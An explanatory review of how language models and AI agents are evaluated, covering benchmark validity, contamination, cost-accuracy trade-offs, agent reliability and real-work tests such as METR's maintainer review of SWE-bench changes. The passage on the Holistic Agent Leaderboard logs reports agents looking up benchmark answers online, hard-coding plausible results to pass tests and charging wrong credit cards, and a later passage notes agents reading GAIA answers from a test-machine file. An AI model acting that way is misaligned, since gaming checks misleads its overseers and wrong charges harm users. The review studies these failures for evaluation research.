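# Evaluating language models by their real-world usefulness rather than their benchmark scores

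## What benchmark scores leave out, and the 2023 Princeton talk

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and produces new text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Developers, buyers and governments mostly compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers must have adopted the set as its shared standard for comparison.

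GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics, is a simple example. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step reasoning, so they assembled word problems with short answers. A tester gives the model each problem, a program compares the model's answer with the stored one, and the score is the share of exact matches. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, call the parts of such a test the phenomenon (reasoning), the task (the word problems) and the metric (exact matching). A score of 90% means the model got nine in ten of these problems right, with these instructions and this rule for what counts as a match. It does not show whether the model would be good at helping a child with homework.

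Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by staff of the European Commission's research centre, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. They also collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about problems with benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

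Their review takes the word "minefield" from the title of a talk in this literature, "Evaluating LLMs is a minefield" (LLM stands for large language model), which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave on 4 October 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named three problems. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's result when a tester words the same question differently. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. In the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor went through three claims that had made news that year, all of which they had already examined in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil (later AI as Normal Technology).

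### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

In the summer of 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and found that the June version was much worse at mathematics and writing code. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had quietly degraded the model, and they took the study as proof.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor re-examined the study's test items. The mathematics test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero, though neither can do any mathematics. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that no small factor would give the answer away. The March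 version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version checked whether the candidate factors divided the number, even when it listed them. The code result had a similar cause. The study checked only whether the output would run as it stood, and the June version had started adding explanatory text around its code.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their conclusion on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour, which is what it does under a particular one. Developers build capability in a long and expensive first round of training, then adjust behaviour cheaply and often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The evidence was consistent with a change in behaviour, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no sign of lost capability. Zou, who co-wrote the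 study, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

The two critics conceded, though, that this distinction is little comfort to people who depend on the model. If a company's software expects bare code, its product breaks when the model starts adding commentary, regardless of what the model can still do. The headline was wrong about capability, but the users who complained may well have been right that the model had become less useful to them.

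### Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, reported that a model's answers to political statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people" leaned towards the Democrats. Narayanan and Kapoor put the same 62 questions to ChatGPT directly for AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52, answered 5 outright, and offered a view on the other 5 after saying that it had no personal opinions. The older GPT-3.5, which ran the free version, declined 33 times and answered 24 outright.

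When Narayanan and Kapoor then made the models pick a multiple-choice option, both gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. The study's own prompt was more restrictive. It required four fields for each statement, including the choices of an average Democrat and an average Republican, and with it the model never declined to answer. They also objected that the study had tested an older model that ChatGPT did not use. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that swapping the order of the Democrat and the Republican in the prompt made the model agree with the Republicans most of the time.

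Prompt sensitivity accounts for part of this, but construct validity is the more serious problem. People worry about a chatbot's politics because it might nudge millions of users in ordinary conversation. The test instead sent the chatbot 62 statements and demanded a grid of answers, which hardly any user does. These problems don't show that ChatGPT was neutral. The two critics said only that the paper provided little evidence either way, and they thought the question worth studying.

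### The bar exam and the medical exam

OpenAI had launched GPT-4 with many exam results, including a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise. Others soon reported that it had passed the USMLE, the licensing exam for American doctors. The scores alone don't show whether the model worked out the answers or had seen them before.

The best evidence of contamination comes from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and dates its problems. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. In their 2023 AI Snake Oil essay, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. The talk's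 slides give a starker version, with perfect results before 5 September and zero afterwards. Contest problems do not become much harder in a week, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation. Given only a problem's title, the model could also produce a link to its contest without internet access.

Exam questions have no such dates, so nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on law or medicine. OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test item. This method could miss a question that had appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. Contamination of the exams therefore remained a suspicion, weaker for some exams than for others. The essay's notes acknowledge that the bar exam was probably new, and that a later study of GPT-4 on the USMLE used questions from behind a paywall.

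The pair's main argument does not need contamination, however. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Nobody's job consists of answering exam questions. An exam is useful only as a predictor of something else.
2. It predicts a person's work because, in people, the skill it tests travels with others. Someone who can reason through an unfamiliar legal problem in an exam hall can usually do so in an office as well.
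3. A language model has read an enormous amount of text that resembles exam questions. Even when a question is new, close relatives of it are in the training data, and the model can get by with much shallower reasoning than a person would need.
4. So a model and a person can get the same score by different means, and the model may lack the skills that the score would imply in a person.
5. The link between exam and work therefore has to be established for models separately, and in 2023 nobody had done so.

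Bar exams are an especially poor measure of a language model's real-world usefulness because they reward subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, over a lawyer's practical skills. According to the 2023 Princeton talk, exam results for language models "tell us almost nothing" about real-world ability.

This seems somewhat too strong. The argument shows that the inference from exam to work is unsupported, not that it is false. Exam scores and usefulness at work might rise together in models too, for different reasons than in people, and we would have to measure both to find out. The argument depends most on its third step, but how much shallow reasoning can achieve is an empirical question, and the answer may change from one model to the next. In the essay's example, small changes to a business-school question fooled ChatGPT, but a reader replied that GPT-4 got the reworded question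 right every time.

Later work on the bar result mostly supports the critics. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, the top-10% figure may have come from a comparison with people who had already failed the exam at least once. Martinez, who re-examined the result, says in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that GPT-4 did worst, compared with practising lawyers, on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's daily work more closely. This also suggests that the exam did contain some information about legal work, which the single overall score concealed.

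Narayanan and Kapoor thought that comparing models with professionals who have internet access, as people do at work, would be a slightly better test but still addressed the wrong question. They wanted studies of professionals doing their real tasks with AI, and pointed to two early ones, on programming and on writing. They also wanted qualitative research to come first, because a number can be misleading when nobody knows what it counts. For example, a Microsoft executive had said that 40% of the code submitted by users of its Copilot assistant was AI-written and unmodified. If most of that code is boilerplate that programmers would otherwise have copied and pasted, Copilot saves them almost no time.

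### Properties that depend on the users

In the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor drew a more general lesson from the bias case, hypothesizing that a chatbot's political bias does not exist independently of a population of users. A model might give slanted answers to questions about taxation and balanced answers to everything else. How far it sways the public would then depend on how many people ask about taxation and how they phrase their questions, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to observe real use, because a better questionnaire would not solve the problem.

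The talk proposed two ways to do so. Researchers would build public collections of real-world use, and AI companies would publish transparency reports like those of social media companies. The pair had set out the second proposal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*. A company would define each category of harmful output, explain how it detects cases, state how often they occurred, and describe its countermeasures and how well they work. The reports would cover people who use a chatbot to harm others, people who rely on wrong medical, legal or financial advice, and people who receive offensive or defamatory material they didn't ask for. The pair answered the obvious objection, cost, by arguing that companies could estimate frequencies from a small sample of conversations, use software for most of the sorting, and have experts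 judge only the rest. They accepted that nobody can report on models that people run on their own machines.

AI companies have since begun to publish some usage data. But the proposal as written would count harms, so a company could comply in full without the public learning whether the chatbot's good answers helped anyone.

*Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*, the AI as Normal Technology note that accompanied the talk's slides, says that current evaluations work badly "especially for questions about their societal impact". It describes the difficulties of people who build models, or compare them for adoption, as somewhat distinct, and says that frameworks such as HELM handle those better. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) scores many models on many tests and reports several qualities, including accuracy, toxicity and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it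 is right). It is therefore a mistake to cite the talk as a general case against using benchmarks to choose a product, although a later paper by the same authors, "AI Agents That Matter", does address the buyer's problem.

### How good are the benchmarks themselves?

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Raji and colleagues questioned the construct validity of benchmarks that claim to measure something general, such as "language understanding". They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover finds arbitrary rooms there, such as "The Carrot Room", and then a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. A benchmark likewise has a finite set of test items, which somebody chose for particular reasons. The makers of GLUE, a benchmark for general language understanding, asked colleagues for ideas,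 received about 30, and narrowed them to about nine, partly based on practical matters such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, took 45% of its pictures from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

Raji and colleagues argued that adding more tasks to a general benchmark would not help. They wanted benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as audits and the study of errors, for broader questions. They also borrowed the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's point that the accuracy needed for a model to be useful depends on the task. An accuracy of 80% may be fine for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more.

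Raji and colleagues argued from two main examples, and Bean and colleagues added statistics. Bean's team selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models from 46,114 papers at leading conferences, and had 29 experts examine them.

| What Bean and colleagues looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
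| Exact matching as at least part of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Any evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were contested. Benchmark makers took all their items from readily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0%. This can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use convenient numbers, so they do not show how a model copes with awkward ones. Even GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues consider generally valid for grade-school mathematics, is probably contaminated, since models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind. The review is also limited because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample did not include benchmarks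 that companies release outside conferences.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see how the scores behave. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different things, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Scoring format was a better predictor of how alike two benchmarks were than the concept being tested, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138. When the researchers used its accuracy score, BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. An item that mentions Maria and John going to the gym and asks who is strong shows why. The right answer is that the text does not say, and a model can miss it through prejudice or bad reasoning. Desai and colleagues caution that they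 did not remove the effect of general ability, which might lift all the scores together.

### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the subject, accepts nearly all of the criticism. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he lists the standard objections and comments, "All of this is true." Yet the field made enormous progress by competing on benchmarks. Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that they made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

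Hardt does not claim that this stability extends to language models. Their makers train them on much of the internet, so one model may score higher just because it had more training relevant to the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. When many tests are combined into a single ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarized Hardt's view as being that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

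Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, defends benchmarks on other grounds. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham argues that a good benchmark informs questions much larger than its own tasks, such as whether AI can do AI research, or how far the second-best developers lag behind the best. Burnham also discusses the pattern that troubles Desai and colleagues, in which scores in supposedly different fields rise and fall together. Epoch uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one index of capability, though Burnham acknowledges not knowing what the index measures. There may be a general factor, something like IQ in people, or companies may just work on every field separately before each release. A 2026 thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in conventional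 analyses appears to stand in for model size. Its own method, which separates size from ability, predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than methods based on size alone.

Those are still predictions of benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Burnham hopes that someone will tie the index to an economic quantity such as revenue, and warns of "benchmaxxing", where a developer pushes up scores while the ability behind them lags. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* explains why defenders and critics of benchmarks so often argue about different things. Defenders think of a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point the right way, while critics think of it as a certificate, which has to be true. Hardt's evidence is about benchmarks as compasses. A hospital could reasonably use a sound ranking to decide which model to try first, but before using that model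 in patient care it would need to know how often the model is wrong on the hospital's own cases, which a ranking doesn't show.

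## Testing agents for cost, shortcuts and reliability

Testing an agent is harder than comparing a chatbot's answers with the right ones. An agent is a language model set up to take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. One attempt at a task may take hundreds of calls to the model, so costs vary widely, and an agent that books flights or edits files can do damage when it fails. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined how researchers were testing agents and found that papers on new agents rarely gave cost much prominence, and that many benchmarks allowed shortcuts.

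### Accuracy and cost

A language model's output is partly random, so a second call can succeed where the first failed. When a programming problem comes with example tests, a developer can keep calling the model until its code passes them. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A record score may therefore reflect a better agent or just more money spent on model calls.

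Kapoor and colleagues studied this on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. They re-ran three leading agents with public code: LDB, which debugs failing programs; LATS, which explores alternative versions of them; and Reflexion, which has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. They compared these with much simpler strategies. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0 to 0.5. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The figures below are averages over five runs, at April 2024 prices.

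| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

Warming matched the best published agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Even a single call to GPT-4 did slightly better than LATS and Reflexion. The LDB paper had reported 75.0% for plain GPT-4 and 95.1% for one of its own agents, but the re-run gave 89.6% and 88.9%. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that planning, reflection and debugging were responsible for the gains. They acknowledged that these techniques might help on problems harder than HumanEval's.

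"AI Agents That Matter" recommends plotting every agent by cost and accuracy. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The comparison also includes mixtures of agents, which puts plain GPT-4 off the frontier. GPT-4 solves 89.6% of the problems for $1.93, while sending a random 76% of them to the warming agent and the rest to the escalation agent would solve about 91% for the same amount. A buyer can ignore agents off the frontier and choose among the remaining options according to budget.

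Developers can also design an agent to keep costs low. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, the team searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. These prompts cut running costs by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search cost a few dollars and paid for itself after about 1,350 questions.

### A benchmark for researchers can mislead buyers

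Researchers testing whether a new training method works have good reason to leave out dollar prices, since prices change and large companies can run models more cheaply, but a company choosing a system for its product needs those prices. Kapoor and colleagues call this second kind of testing downstream evaluation, and they object to using other measures in place of cost. Mistral, a French AI company, had promoted a model with a chart that replaced price with the number of active parameters (those the model uses on any given piece of text). On that chart, its Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about as much as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

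NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, shows how a test's design can cause the same trouble. One main way to answer such questions is to give a long-context model the entire novel. The other is retrieval, which searches the novel for relevant passages, in this case ten of 1,000 characters each, and gives the model only those. Kapoor and colleagues found both about 68% accurate. Running the benchmark cost $52.80 with retrieval and $99.80 with long context, so retrieval looked about half as expensive.

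NovelQA gives the model all the questions about a novel at once, so a long-context model processes each book only once. Real readers ask one question at a time, and the model then has to process the book again for each question. The team calculated that a single question about a new novel costs about 5 cents with retrieval and $1.12 with long context, about 22 times as much. NovelQA is a good test of whether models can handle long texts, but a company that used it to plan a chatbot for readers could pick a design that costs 20 times as much as it needs to. The team's remedy is to publish the number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) next to the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

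### Shortcuts and held-out tests

Contamination is a risk for agents as it is for plain models, but agent developers can inflate a score even more directly by writing knowledge of the test into the scaffold. In the extreme case, an agent could be a lookup table of the benchmark's answers. The usual protection is a held-out test set, a set of items that the benchmark's makers keep from developers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that what the makers should hold back depends on how general an ability they want to measure, and they distinguish four levels of generality.

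| Level | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so or planned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: one task, unchanging conditions | US grade-school mathematics | New items of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific: one task, changing conditions | Booking flights, even after the website changes | Items that differ from the public ones | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general: any task in a field | Anything a person might do on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
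| General-purpose: many fields | Both web browsing and robotics | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had or planned a suitable held-out set, and 7 had neither a held-out set nor stated plans for one. The team often had to guess which level a benchmark's makers had in mind, so another reader might count a little differently.

WebArena was one of the benchmarks without a held-out set. It has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. The top agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, more than twice as many as the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 percentage points more than the runner-up. Its developers had hand-written rules for the benchmark's specific tasks. To reach a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This rule would break if Reddit changed its address format, and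 such rules don't help on sites they weren't written for. Even if each rule worked 99% of the time, an agent that needed 30 of them per task would finish only about 74% of its tasks.

STeP's developers wanted to show how to combine fixed routines for tasks that are known in advance. The design makes sense for that and was not cheating, but the 35.8% figure would mislead a buyer who took it as an estimate for the web in general. It was unreliable even as a WebArena score, because the developers had dropped 8 tasks and counted some failures as successes, and a limit on how often users could post to the Reddit copy interfered with 30 of its 129 tasks.

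Kapoor and colleagues also describe how agent benchmarks can underestimate an agent's usefulness. The benchmarks usually leave the agent alone, whereas people at work correct it, answer its questions and approve important steps. In one study they cite, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems, which would include some that GPT-4 could solve alone. Still, a buyer who looked only at the unaided score would have thought the model useless for such work. Tests with people are expensive, and the results depend on those people's skill, which helps explain why such tests are rare.

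### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) puts much of this programme into practice. The leaderboard, HAL, covers nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service. For the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, the team tested nine models in 21,730 task attempts, at a cost of about $40,000. They cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

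More expensive runs were often no more accurate. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier of cost and accuracy for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on it for seven. The choice of scaffold also mattered a great deal. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, GPT-5 in one scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40.0% for $1,577.

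The most surprising result is that higher reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model write out more intermediate thinking before it acts, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. "High" effort for the Claude models also meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) points out that HAL has only one run for each combination of scaffold and model. Some of the benchmarks also have only about 50 tasks, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. More reasoning does not seem to have reliably helped these 2025 models, but it is hard to say from these results that it hurt them.

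Repeating runs is expensive, since testing one agent across HAL's benchmarks costs roughly $800. Ndzomga, who also worked on HAL, suggests using only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents have solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserves the ranking of agents, but their actual scores are much harder to recover from the smaller set.

The HAL team also searched the full logs of what the agents did, using a language-model tool called Docent, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes charged the wrong credit card, which lowers an accuracy score no more than declining to book would.

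Other logs showed that some scores were too low. On the three benchmarks the team analysed in most detail, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On AssistantBench, Claude Opus 4.1 withheld correct answers it had found because it was instructed not to guess. After paying for the runs, the team also discovered that a scaffold distributed with the customer-service benchmark contained actual test items as examples, and had to discard those results.

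On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research from its code, a score can fall far short of what a model can do. The best result on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) site with a scaffold written for this benchmark is 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, scored 77.8% with a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 95.5% after people corrected the automatic grading. The Princeton team then declared the benchmark solved, and has since stopped adding new models to HAL so that it can work on reliability.

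### Reliability

Suppose two agents both average 80% on a benchmark. The steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance on every task. If the tester runs each task once, they get about the same score. Over five runs, the steady agent succeeds every time on 80% of tasks, but the erratic agent does so on only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one success in five is enough, the erratic agent solves 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, of tasks, and the steady agent still solves 80%. A programmer with good tests might well prefer the erratic agent and rerun it when it fails. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised would want the steady one, because staff can learn which requests to keep away from it.

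Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance.

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost.
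- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users word their instructions differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks its operating rules and how serious the consequences are.

The metric for consistent outcomes is

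C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. A task that the agent always solves contributes 1, a task that it always fails also contributes 1, and a task that it solves half the time contributes 0. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if the tester runs each task many times. With only five runs, which is what Rabanser and colleagues used, it would average about 0.49, because a short series tends to look more uniform than the agent really is.

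The score for robustness to rewording is an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of it, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were.

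Agents' accuracy rose much faster than their reliability. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but almost not at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are no better than earlier models at predicting which tasks they will fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

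### Objections to the reliability measures

The significance of the flat trend depends on how reliability is scored. The least accurate agent on the tracker gets 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the other fourteen, presumably because it fails so regularly. A weak agent can therefore start with a fairly high reliability score, which leaves less room to improve in reliability than in accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one is not entirely independent. The individual metrics are therefore more informative than the overall score.

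A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of draft papers, liked the study but objected to the equal weights, because a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures. The reviewer also doubted whether the agents' own reports of confidence are a good basis for measuring predictability, and noted that the safety scores depend on another AI model whose reliability as a judge is unknown. Rabanser and colleagues accept several of these points and add that they used only one scaffold per benchmark.

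The February 2026 draft contained a statistical error that gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. The team corrected it after four readers noticed it. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from copies online, and blocked both. They report that the general trend held after the corrections and the addition of newer models.

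A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as their accuracy approaches 100%. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but say that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In their blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it. They concede that a straight-line projection of their own data reaches full reliability in about three years, but they don't believe it, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess, but their data cannot show whether it is right.

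*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. It also warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks and the judge. Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that nobody can yet calculate this probability for agents, because there is no fixed description of the requests and conditions they will meet. They advise companies to build tests from their own cases, and to hold agents that act alone to a much higher standard than agents whose work a person checks.

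## Testing AI on real jobs and open-ended projects

A company can test AI on its own cases, but measuring AI's usefulness more widely requires tasks from many kinds of work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is one of the most standardized collections of such tasks. OpenAI chose the fields by their share of GDP, and experts judge the finished work. However, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, quoted results often come from GDPval-AA, a version that a language model grades. Those scores are weaker evidence than expert judgments that a professional would accept the work.

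In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI affects some parts of the economy far more than others and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but the results would be of little use to people in the omitted fields, such as estate agents.

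### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that people had already completed for pay. The 240 projects come from platforms such as Upwork and include game development, 3D modelling, video production and data analysis. Austin County News Online reported that they represent over 6,000 hours of human work worth $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

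At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By mid-2026 the best agents were still below 5%, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. A business relying on that figure would have badly underestimated the best agents within months. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

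The score is easier to interpret than an exam result because it counts projects that a client would probably have accepted. But a score of 41% does not mean that a client could hand over 41% of their projects and save the full cost, because they would not know in advance which projects the agent would get right, and somebody would have to check all of them.

### Code that passes the tests

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, also come from real work. They are 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source software projects. A problem counts as solved if the agent's change to the code passes a set of automated tests. In the real projects, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the software.

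METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured how much this matters. It had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as failures. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

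METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, to see how consistent maintainers are. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

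Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the software, and some did not fix the reported problem at all. The last kind is the most worrying for a buyer, because the tests had marked the problem as solved.

METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally receive comments and revise the work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. About half of the "solved" problems seem to have needed more work, which could have ranged from a few minutes' tidying to starting again. METR also found signs that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

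Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. METR checked a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. In the SWE-bench Verified projects METR studied, the tests seem to have been too lenient much more often than too strict.

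### Epoch AI's own work

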